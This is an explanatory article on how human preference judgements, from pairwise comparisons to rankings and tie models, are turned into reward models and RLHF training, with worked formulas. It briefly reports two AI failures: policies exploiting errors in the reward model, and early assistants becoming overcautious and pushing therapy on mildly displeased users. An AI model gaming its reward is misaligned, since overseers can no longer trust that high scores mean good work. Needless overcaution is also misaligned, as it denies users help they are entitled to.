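# Comparisons, Rankings and Ratings: How People's Judgements Guide Machine Learning Systems

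## How human judgements enter a learning system

Learning from human judgements is a family of machine learning methods in which people evaluate a system's outputs and their evaluations shape what it produces later. Developers use these methods when they cannot write the goal down as a formula. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful reply, although most people can tell a good one from a bad one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls preference data a "proxy signal" because developers optimise against it for lack of a precise model of what people want. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts the large language models behind chatbots. Researchers have also applied such methods to simulated robots, video games and image generators.

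### One query and its possible answers

Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, takes its running example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on replies from many language models. The question was whether the system knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replied with only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The annotator (the person who gives the judgement) preferred GPT-4's reply.

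The two replies are the candidates. The query is everything the annotator faced: the question, the candidates and the answers the annotator could choose from. The system then stores only the question, the reply that won and the reply that lost. It does not record whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the fuller wording or the advice to check, and this cannot be worked out from a single answer of this kind.

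The same person would have given a different kind of answer through a different interface. In the table, A is the Zuma reply, B is the Ramaphosa reply, and C and D are two other replies to the same question.

| Form of answer | What the annotator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two candidates | B beats A |
| Ranking | Puts three or more candidates in order | B, C, A, D |
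| Best-worst choice | Names only the best and the worst of a small set | B best, D worst |
| Graded comparison | Picks the better of two and records by how much | B is much better than A |
| Rating | Judges one candidate on a fixed scale | B gets 6 out of 7, or a thumbs up |

Pairwise comparisons, rankings and best-worst choices are ordinal, meaning they show the order of the items but not the size of the differences between them. Designers use graded comparisons and ratings in the hope of also capturing the size of those differences, which is cardinal information. Even if one person's ratings do capture it, their 6 may not mean the same as someone else's.

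### From answers to scores

Whatever form the answers take, most systems reduce them to one number per candidate. Statisticians call this number a latent score because they infer it from the judgements with a statistical model instead of observing it directly. People contradict each other and themselves, so the candidate with the higher score doesn't always win. The models therefore convert scores into probabilities of winning.

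In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered people who compare weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. Each look at a specimen produces a momentary impression of its quality, and the impression fluctuates from one occasion to the next. Thurstone defined the scale so that the impressions of any one specimen follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve around a typical value *S*, which serves as its score. The observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The general law is

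$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2c\,d_1 d_2}$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the spreads of the two sets of impressions, and $c$ is the correlation between them (a generous mood may lift both specimens at once). The quantity $x_{12}$ is the share of judgements in favour of specimen 1, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. Thurstone also gave a simplified version for "rather coarse scaling", with no correlation and with one common spread as the unit. The square root then shrinks to √2, and the law turned around reads

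$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_1 - S_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. No physical measurement enters anywhere; Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, later called the unit "frankly subjective". For a single observer the bell curve is a matter of definition. For a group it is an assumption, and Thurstone thought it safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Systems that pool the answers of many annotators lean on the group version.

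The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler link in 1952. Each candidate *i* has a positive strength $\pi_i$, and its chance of beating candidate *j* is its share of their combined strength. With the logarithm of the strength as the score, $s_i = \log \pi_i$, the chance depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

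The symbol σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the Ramaphosa reply has a score of 1 and the Zuma reply a score of 0, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the Ramaphosa reply should win about 73 comparisons in 100. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and no gap gives 50%. Thurstone's simplified formula gives 76% for a gap of 1, but the two scales use different units. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that fitting both models to the same data usually gives very similar results.

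A taste test in Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, shows how the model can estimate the result of a comparison nobody made. Tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product but never compared version 3 with version 4. The fitted strengths of versions 1 to 4 were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. These give version 2 an 83% chance of beating version 1, close to the 80% of tastings it actually won (112 out of 140). The same strengths give version 3 about a 62% chance of beating version 4. The model uses three free numbers to cover all six pairings, instead of a separate probability for each. Bradley checked the fit and found no reason to doubt the model.

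Using a single score for each candidate limits the preferences that the Bradley–Terry formula can represent. Under the formula, odds multiply along a chain, so if one candidate beats a second 73% of the time, and the second beats a third 73% of the time, the first must beat the third 88% of the time. Preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, break this rule, and Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that no set of scores can reproduce them.

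### Comparisons fix differences and nothing else

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives the replies 101 and 100, but the difference is still 1 and the predicted chance is still 73%. For any constant *k*, (*s*₁ + *k*) − (*s*₂ + *k*) = *s*₁ − *s*₂, and since the formula contains only the difference, no number of comparisons can reveal *k*. In statistical terms, as Liu and colleagues note, pairwise data identify only reward differences. The zero point is therefore a convention. Bradley and Terry made the strengths add up to 1; others set the average score, or the score of some reference candidate, to zero.

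A pair of excellent replies and a pair of dreadful ones can produce the same record of wins and losses, and their fitted scores will then be the same too. Judging whether a reply is good enough to send therefore requires other information.

The size of the gap between two scores is meaningful, however, because people's choices are inconsistent. Doubling the scores to 2 and 0 raises the predicted 73% to 88%. If annotators choose the Ramaphosa reply 73 times in 100, the estimated gap is about 1. If they choose it every time, and no other comparisons link the two replies, a larger gap always fits slightly better, so there is no finite best estimate. Ordinal answers can thus yield cardinal scores, but only with an assumption about how human error is distributed.

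### The training loss of a reward model

Each of the four products in the taste test had its own score. That approach fails for a language model, which can produce endless different replies, because annotators will see almost none of them. Developers instead use a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to predict the latent score of new candidates. They usually build one by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, where *x* is the question and *y* is the reply.

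The training rule follows from the Bradley–Terry formula in a few steps. For one comparison, in which reply $y_w$ won and reply $y_l$ lost, the model assigns to the annotator's actual choice the probability $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of all *N* recorded choices together is the product of these terms. The best network is the one that makes this product as large as possible. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to handle, so one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, then flips the sign so that smaller is better, and divides by *N*:

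$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_n, y_{w,n}) - r(x_n, y_{l,n})\big)$$

If the two replies again have scores of 1 and 0, the comparison adds 0.31 to the sum (before the division by *N*) when the annotator chose the reply with the higher score, and 1.31 when the annotator chose the other. Training raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the other's, with a strength equal to the probability that the network had given to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.27 when the network and annotator agree and 0.73 when they disagree. Surprising answers therefore move the scores most, even if they were accidental clicks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, guarded against such errors by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, since people's error rate does not fall to zero even when one candidate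 is far better.

The missing zero point is a slightly worse problem here because annotators compare replies to the same question. Adding a different constant to the scores for each question would leave the loss unchanged, so the comparisons don't establish that a score of 2 on a cookery question equals a score of 2 on a legal one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted all scores so that replies written by their annotators averaged zero. This sets the overall level but not the constants for individual questions.

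The reward models give an idea of how well systems could predict people's preferences at the time. They picked the reply that annotators preferred in 72.4% of cases for annotators whose answers had been used in training, and in 69.6% for annotators whose answers had not. Both figures are close to the rate at which annotators agreed with one another, about 73%.

### Three uses for the scores

**Training a model** is the use that made the method famous. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Left alone, this process tends to find replies that exploit errors in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

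$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL is a standard measure of how far their probabilities differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gives each of the two replies about South Africa a probability of 50%. With scores of 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the better reply ends up with 73% of the probability. With τ = 0.5, or with both scores doubled, it gets 88%. The size of the gap between scores therefore affects the finished model, but adding the same constant to every score does not. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, uses the same solution in reverse. It calculates the score from the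 ratio between new and starting probabilities and uses that ratio in the Bradley–Terry loss, so it can train the language model without a separate reward model.

People can give their judgements in stages during training. Christiano and colleagues used a repeating loop. A simulated robot moved, a person compared clips one to two seconds long, the reward model updated, and the robot practised using the new scores. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach the robot a backflip.

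**Steering a search** has the more modest aim of finding one good option, and it does not require changing a generating model. Suppose somebody is adjusting the colours of a photograph with five sliders and wants one setting that looks right. The program shows two versions, the person picks one, and the program uses the answers so far to choose which versions to show next, usually with Bayesian optimisation or dueling bandits. The scores serve mainly to guide the search, so a badly wrong estimate for an ugly setting does no harm as long as the search stays away from it.

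**Selecting among finished candidates** is the least demanding use of a reward model. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* replies to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If the scores ordered the replies perfectly and the samples were independent, the chance of getting a reply from the top tenth of what the model writes would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one sample, 34% for four and 81% for sixteen. The language model has to write *n* replies for every question, however. Reward models also make mistakes, and the more replies they score, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because of a mistake. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring or stretching a set of positive scores would not change which reply is selected.

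The candidates can also be larger than replies. Ouyang and colleagues used reward-model scores to decide which saved version of a network to keep. They also used the scores to pick the winner of a small contest in which two of them each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put before GPT-3's instructions. Public leaderboards treat whole language models as the candidates and give each one a Bradley–Terry score.

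### From handwriting to chatbots

The mathematics of pairwise comparison is much older than its use in machine learning. In the 1920s, while Thurstone was scaling handwriting and opinions, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out what is now called the Bradley–Terry formula for chess tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952; Bradley was interested in food tasting, and one of their examples was roast pork from hogs on different diets. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice, and the Elo ratings of chess players use a close relative of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns behaviour from comparisons instead of numerical rewards, to two independent papers of 2011. Christiano and colleagues applied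 it to deep neural networks in 2017, and other researchers applied it to text from 2019. In 2022, annotators preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. By 2024 pairwise comparison had become so common that many people treated RLHF as another name for it, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), which calls it "a very limited way to provide feedback".

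## The case for choosing between two options

A pairwise comparison requires little effort from the annotator, which its advocates consider its main strength. The instructions fit in one sentence, since annotators only have to pick the better of two options and don't need to learn what separates a 5 from a 6 on a rating scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the format's continued use and adds that the answers fit naturally into choice models such as Bradley–Terry.

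Annotators also don't need a shared scale to compare replies. Suppose a strict annotator would give the Zuma reply 2 out of 7 and the Ramaphosa reply 4, while a generous one would give them 4 and 6. If a developer pools these ratings, the strict annotator's score for the good reply equals the generous annotator's score for the bad one. Both would pick the Ramaphosa reply if asked to compare. A person's comparisons stay the same when their scale is stretched or shifted, including when their standards drift over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They published no figures on this, so it is a report from experience.

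The strongest argument concerns tasks where people can recognize a good result but can neither define nor produce one. For example, a person cannot show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip. Kaufmann and colleagues note that even when people can demonstrate a task, a system that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often don't demonstrate what they would want from a machine (a hasty driver may want a cautious car). Lambert points out that telling a good written answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

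This argument assumes that the annotator can recognise the better result, but sometimes they can't. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that people judging replies for the AI company Anthropic often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A legal or medical claim takes much longer to check than a link, which takes seconds.

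### The model case: robots and video games

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues show the format at its best. The researchers used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, each with an existing scoring formula. They hid the formulas from the learning system and used them only to measure progress, so the system learned about the goal entirely from comparisons of short clips.

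The researchers chose the shortest clips for which the time per answer grew in proportion to clip length, about 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games. With very short clips, annotators spent most of their time working out what was going on. The system learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame of video. Matching the same results with single still frames would have taken many more comparisons.

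The contractors who did most of the judging had instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the system had got into its situation. Before judging a game, they had to play it for five minutes. They pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the better clip, up for a tie, and down for "can't tell". They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
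|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear learning on most, equal to training on the true score on some |
| Robot backflip | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of judging |
| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | Worked much of the time, but changes of background confused the system |

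For comparison, the researchers also trained systems on answers from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's. They worked better than the program's for a robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot. Results varied more in the games. In the driving game Enduro, annotators rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the system trained on their answers did better than one trained on the true score with a comparable algorithm. In Qbert, the system trained on human answers never learned to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

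The evidence has some weaknesses. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, one of the researchers judged two of the eight robot tasks, and the researchers judged all three new behaviours (the last three rows of the table). The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected every comparison at the start of training, in a test with simulated answers, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on forever.

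### What the annotator sees

For chatbots, the natural unit to compare is one reply in a conversation. Anthropic published one of the earliest screens for this task, which Bai and colleagues describe. The worker typed a message and saw two replies above a row of eight buttons, which ran from a strong preference for reply A to a strong preference for reply B. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The screen also had room for notes and for a rating of the whole conversation. Some workers could rewrite a reply, and the system then recorded the new version as better than the original. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that a related Anthropic project showed workers only two replies to keep the screen simple.

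Users of consumer products also choose between two replies during ordinary use. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen that showed him two replies so similar in content that it was hard to say what choosing one would mean. He calls interface design "more of an art than a science", because researchers have hardly studied how small changes to the screen affect people's choices.

Who should judge the replies is an open question. In Anthropic's interface, the person who wrote the message also picked the reply. That person knows best what they wanted, but may favour a reply that flatters them. A separate judge avoids this problem, but a live conversation then has to pause until the judge chooses.

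Designers usually hide which system wrote each reply, so that people judge the reply instead of the brand. Even without the name, a reply's speed may influence their judgement. Anthropic's workers noticed that some models were slower than others, and Lambert remarks that users can take a very fast reply as a sign of a less intelligent model. Showing both replies at the same time removes that clue.

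Position needs similar care. Suppose that appearing on the left adds half a point to a reply's score, and that the Ramaphosa reply is truly one point better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it wins 82% of the time on the left and 62% on the right. If the program always puts it on the same side, the estimate is too high or too low. If the program chooses the side at random, the reply wins 72% of the time, close to the correct 73%. Randomising therefore stops position from favouring either candidate, though it slightly shrinks the estimated gap. A developer who records the position can also estimate its effect along with the scores. *Paired comparisons with ties* (Linacre, 1995) refers to a 1977 extension of the Bradley–Terry model by Davidson and Beaver that does this.

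### One question or one per criterion

An annotator who is asked only "Which is better?" has to weigh everything at once. If one reply is more useful and the other is safer, the annotator decides which matters more, and the data contain only the final choice. Christiano and colleagues kept the single question but set the priorities in advance. They told annotators to judge the one-legged robot first on movement to the right, and to consider height only if the two clips were roughly tied on movement.

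Bai and colleagues instead collected two separate sets of data. For the helpfulness set, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The sets contained about 118,000 and 44,000 comparisons respectively. The two qualities conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance at predicting choices in the other. Asking workers a single question that combined both qualities could have hidden this conflict. A reward model trained on both sets learned both qualities, and larger models performed better on the mixture.

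Separating the criteria postpones the trade-off, since somebody still has to combine them. Anthropic faced it when deciding how many prompts of each kind to use in training. Early versions of the assistant had learned to be too cautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The team partly corrected this by raising the share of helpfulness prompts.

The wording of the harmlessness question caused a further problem. For an isolated pair of replies, asking which is more harmful gives the same information as asking which is less harmful. In a running conversation, the wording matters because the conversation continues from the chosen reply. Picking the more harmful reply each time made the conversations worse, so the data contained few examples of a really good response to a harmful request, such as explaining why the request is harmful. The reward model learned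 what to avoid but little about what to do instead. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers pick the better reply, although in early trials this had confused workers, who were trying to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour.

### Ties, and pairs nobody can judge

Annotators will see pairs that seem equal to them, so the designer has to decide which answers to allow besides choosing one option. An answer of "equal" is evidence that the two scores are close, while "cannot compare" gives no evidence about them. Christiano and colleagues therefore discarded every "can't tell" and counted each tie as half a vote for each clip. A tie then adds 0.69 to the training loss if the two scores are the same and 0.81 if they are one point apart, so training moves the scores closer together.

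An answer of "both bad" judges the replies against a standard, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent. Anthropic's screen had no tie button, but its instructions told workers to press one of the two middle buttons if the replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. Bai and colleagues then deleted all answers with the weakest degree of preference. This removed the answers given with the middle buttons, and with them the information that some pairs of replies were both poor.

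A statistical model can also treat a tie as an outcome in its own right. Statisticians worked on this in the 1960s; Agresti (1992) notes that three competing tie models, from 1960, 1967 and 1970, were all tried out on the same 1958 experiment with 30 secretaries. The 1970 model, by Davidson, keeps the strengths $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ of the Bradley–Terry model and adds one number, δ, for how readily people declare ties:

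$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \delta\sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j}} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\delta\sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j}}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \delta\sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j}}$$

If the Ramaphosa reply has a score of 1 and the Zuma reply a score of 0, their strengths are 2.72 and 1. With δ set to 0.5, the weight of a tie is 0.5 × √2.72, or 0.82, and the three weights add up to 4.54. The Ramaphosa reply wins 60% of the time, the Zuma reply wins 22%, and 18% of answers are ties. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) shows that two equally strong candidates tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), here 20%, and that ties become rarer as the gap in scores grows. With a gap of 4, only 6% of answers would be ties. Among the answers that are not ties, the Ramaphosa reply still wins 73%, the same share as in the Bradley–Terry model.

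Rao and Kupper's 1967 model instead assumes that an annotator declares a tie when the difference they perceive is no larger than some threshold $\eta$, so the chance of a win is $\sigma(s_i - s_j - \eta)$. With a threshold that also gives equal candidates a 20% chance of a tie, the model predicts 64% wins, 20% losses and 16% ties for the two replies. The two models would be hard to tell apart on a single pair.

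If Davidson's model is right, deleting ties does not distort the estimated gap, because the ratio of wins to losses stays the same. It only leaves fewer answers to estimate it from. The trouble starts when some pairs produce far more ties than the model expects. Suppose annotators give 100 answers on each of two pairs:

| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half-wins |
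|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 60 | 22 | 18 | 73% | 69% |
| Pair 2 | 6 | 2 | 92 | 75% | 52% |

The two pairs look alike once the ties are removed, although 92 people in 100 saw no difference in the second. A language model trained on the remaining judgements would learn to strongly favour one reply for an improvement that few people notice.

Half-wins avoid this, but the lecture slides *Extended Bradley-Terry models* (2010) call the method a crude approximation. It does put candidates in the right order. Firth and colleagues note that when every pair meets equally often, Davidson's model ranks candidates exactly as a points table would, with two points for a win and one for a tie. But half-wins make the gaps between candidates too small. In the first pair, 69% corresponds to a gap of 0.8 instead of 1.

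At best, forcing a choice has the same effect. If undecided annotators guess at random, their answers split evenly and the gap shrinks to about 0.8, with extra noise. If they instead pick the longer reply or the one on the left, their ties are recorded as a preference for length or position, and no one can tell from the data which answers were guesses.

Real votes produce ties that a single δ cannot describe. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both tie models to votes from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and found errors on ties above 10%. When they let the tendency to tie depend on which two chatbots were compared, the errors fell about a hundredfold.

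Developers who train models have often chosen to discard pairs of replies that are close in quality. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, cite Meta's Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs with similar replies, and Alibaba's Qwen2, whose developers paired only the best and worst of several. To test the effect of discarding such pairs, Chen and colleagues had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two closest in quality made a tied pair. When they added the tied pairs to ordinary direct preference optimisation and labelled the marginally better translation as the winner, the trained model's translations got worse, which supports discarding close pairs. When they instead labelled the pairs as ties and used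 Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's formula in the loss, adding them no longer made the translations worse. The trained model also stayed closer to its starting point, which follows from the mathematics, because if people are evenly split on two replies, the ideal trained model produces them in the same proportion as the starting model did.

So the harm came from recording ties as wins, but the ties in this experiment came from an automatic measure, not from people who had looked and seen no difference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports gains from modelling ties and gives the lack of human-labelled ties as its main limitation. A tie button takes very little work to add, and a developer can delete the ties later but can't recover them from forced guesses.

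### One bit at a time

The main complaint about pairwise comparison is that each answer carries little information. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If a reward model already gives one reply a 95% chance of winning, the answer carries about 0.3 bits on average. Putting 100 candidates in order takes at least 525 comparisons, even with annotators who never make a mistake. Annotators also give the same answer, "B is better", whether B is slightly clearer than A or A is dangerous nonsense. Bıyık (2022), who works in robotics and advocates comparisons, makes the same complaint in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*. A demonstration shows what the person would do at every moment, whereas a comparison of two whole movements yields a single choice.

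Advocates reply that the answers are cheap, so researchers can collect many of them. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent per answer. The computing for the same experiment cost about $25. They collected roughly 100 times as many comparisons as earlier work in which people judged whole runs of behaviour, with less than ten times the human effort.

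Collecting many answers on the same pair also recovers some of the missing information about the size of the gap, but slowly. If 73 out of 100 people prefer one reply, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.45. Reward models are rarely trained on 100 answers about one pair, so they have to combine information from many similar pairs.

There is also some evidence that richer answers are not automatically better. Christiano and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the system learned from the exact true score of each clip. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. On the games neither approach was consistently better. The result depends on how the network used the scores, and a better method might have got more out of them, but it shows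 that even perfectly accurate scores can be hard to learn from. Anthropic recorded how strong each preference was, but apart from deleting the weakest ones it treated all comparisons alike.

How well the reply holds up depends on how much time and money it takes to examine the options. Two 1.5-second clips take almost no time to watch, so another answer can be collected within seconds. Bıyık's robots are slower and more expensive to run, so he has the robot choose its questions carefully instead of asking many of them. Long texts also take time to compare. An annotator who has spent twenty minutes reading two reports has already done nearly all the work, and recording only which one was better discards most of what the annotator learned.

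## The case for ranking or choosing among several options

Advocates of showing annotators more than two replies at once argue that it saves effort. An annotator who has read a question and two replies only has to read one more to compare all three. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early project that trained language models on human choices, people picked the best of four texts, which spread the effort of reading and understanding the prompt over more options. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) give the same reason for collecting ranked lists.

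Choosing among several options saves more reading when the text they share is long and the options are short. One of the 2019 project's examples is an article of up to 1,000 words with 100-word summaries. At the maximum length, comparing two summaries means reading 1,200 words, and choosing among four means reading 1,400, only 17% more. With a 20-word question and 500-word replies, going from two options to four nearly doubles the reading, from 1,020 words to 2,020.

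Some timings support the claim that annotators spend most of their time reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to read a difficult query and two long replies and pick the better one. When they also marked passages in both replies, they took 455 seconds, 9% longer. Further questions about texts that people have already read therefore add little time. A third reply adds more, because people still have to read it.

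### What an annotator can say about four replies

In the earlier example of four replies about the South African president, the full ranking was B, C, A, D, and the best-worst choice named B as the best and D as the worst. Larger queries can take two more forms. In a best-of-*k* choice (here best-of-four), the annotator names only the best reply, B. In a groupwise comparison, the annotator sees two sets of candidates and picks the better set as a whole.

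*From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) lists the six pairs that a full ranking of four options, A, B, C and D, settles. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) shows that choosing the best and worst options settles five of them. If B is best and D is worst, then B beats the other three and A and C both beat D, so only the order of A and C remains open. Choosing only the best option settles the three pairs that include B.

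| Answer | Possible answers | Information at most | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Best-of-four choice | 4 | 2 bits | 3 |
| Best-worst choice among four | 12 | 3.6 bits | 5 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 bits | 6 |

The information in an annotator's answer, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. Choosing the best of four replies therefore gives two bits, compared with one for a pairwise comparison. If the question is short and the replies are long, it also takes about twice as much reading, so the annotator provides no more information for the amount read. Ranking all four replies takes the same reading as choosing the best one but gives about 4.6 bits.

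The differences in how much information these forms of judgement provide grow with the number of candidates. With nine candidates, a full ranking gives the order of 36 pairs and provides up to 18.5 bits of information. A best-worst choice gives the order of 15 pairs and provides up to 6.2 bits, and a best-of-nine choice gives the order of 8 pairs and provides up to 3.2 bits.

These counts leave out the effort of deciding. Sorting four replies by comparing two at a time can take five comparisons, even with the most efficient method. Finding both the best and the worst takes four, and finding only the best takes three. For nine replies, the numbers are 19, 12 and 8. A ranking therefore saves reading but not much thinking. It also records judgements people would otherwise make silently. Suppose an annotator reads four replies in turn and keeps the best so far. If every order of the four is equally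 likely, recording all three choices would give about 2.7 bits, while recording only the best reply would give 2. A developer can thus get part of the benefit from ordinary pairwise comparisons, as long as they all concern the same question and the annotator doesn't have to start again each time.

### Scores from best-worst choices

Researchers developed best-worst choice in the late 1980s, according to *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*. Respondents can pick the best and worst of several whole alternatives, such as three medical treatments, or of the features of a single alternative. The primer *Discrete choice experiments* notes that a best-worst choice among three candidates gives a full ranking. Sets usually contain four candidates.

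The usual scoring method needs only counting. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) gives the formula

$$s(i) = \frac{\text{times } i \text{ was best} - \text{times } i \text{ was worst}}{\text{times } i \text{ appeared}}$$

If a reply appears in eight sets and is chosen as best in five and worst in one, its score is (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* cites work in which about twice as many sets as items gave reliable scores. For 100 replies, that means 200 questions, with each reply appearing in eight of them on average. Comparing every pair of replies would take 4,950 questions, but that figure overstates the advantage of best-worst choice, because the Bradley–Terry model can also estimate scores from a fraction of the pairs.

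Simply counting how often people choose each reply ignores the quality of the replies it was compared with. A mediocre reply shown beside three terrible ones looks better than it should. Spreading the replies evenly over many random sets reduces the problem, and a statistical model of the choices can correct for it.

### The Plackett–Luce model

The standard model for whole rankings takes its name from Luce's work of 1959 and R. L. Plackett's of 1975. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator first picks the best candidate, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, a candidate's chance is its share of the combined strength of the candidates still available. If we number the candidates in the order the annotator gave them, the probability of the ranking is

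$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_{i+1} + \dots + \pi_k}$$

where ≻ means "ranks above" and the $\pi_i$ are strengths, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose B, C, A and D have strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The annotator puts B first with probability 4/10. C then comes next with probability 3/6, and A with probability 2/3, which leaves D for last place. The ranking B, C, A, D therefore has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.13. It is the most likely of the 24 orders, but annotators would still give a different one 87% of the time. The exact reverse has a probability of about 1%.

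The model also gives probabilities for incomplete answers. The probability that B is chosen as the best of four is 0.4, which comes from the first step alone. The answer "B best, D worst" fits two rankings, B, C, A, D (probability 0.13) and B, A, C, D (probability 0.10), which add up to a probability of 0.23. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes that the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are only two candidates.

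The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the presence of other candidates does not affect the choice between any two. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) connects this assumption to the axiom from which Luce started. The assumption fails when some candidates are nearly identical. Suppose people are evenly split between two different replies, and the developer adds a third that is almost identical to the first. Under the model, each reply now wins a third of the time. But people who see no difference between the copies would still pick the second reply half the time. This problem matters in practice because a language model that answers the same question several times can easily produce such copies.

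### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Developers who already have software for pairwise comparisons can split each ranking into pairs and use the Bradley–Terry loss. The ranking B, C, A, D becomes six comparisons: B beats C, B beats A, B beats D, C beats A, C beats D, and A beats D.

The software then treats them as six independent answers, although they all come from a single order. If B beats C and C beats A in that order, then B must beat A. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are consistent with a ranking. With the strengths above, multiplying the six Bradley–Terry probabilities gives 0.09 for the ranking instead of 0.13, because the product leaves some probability for circular results that cannot occur.

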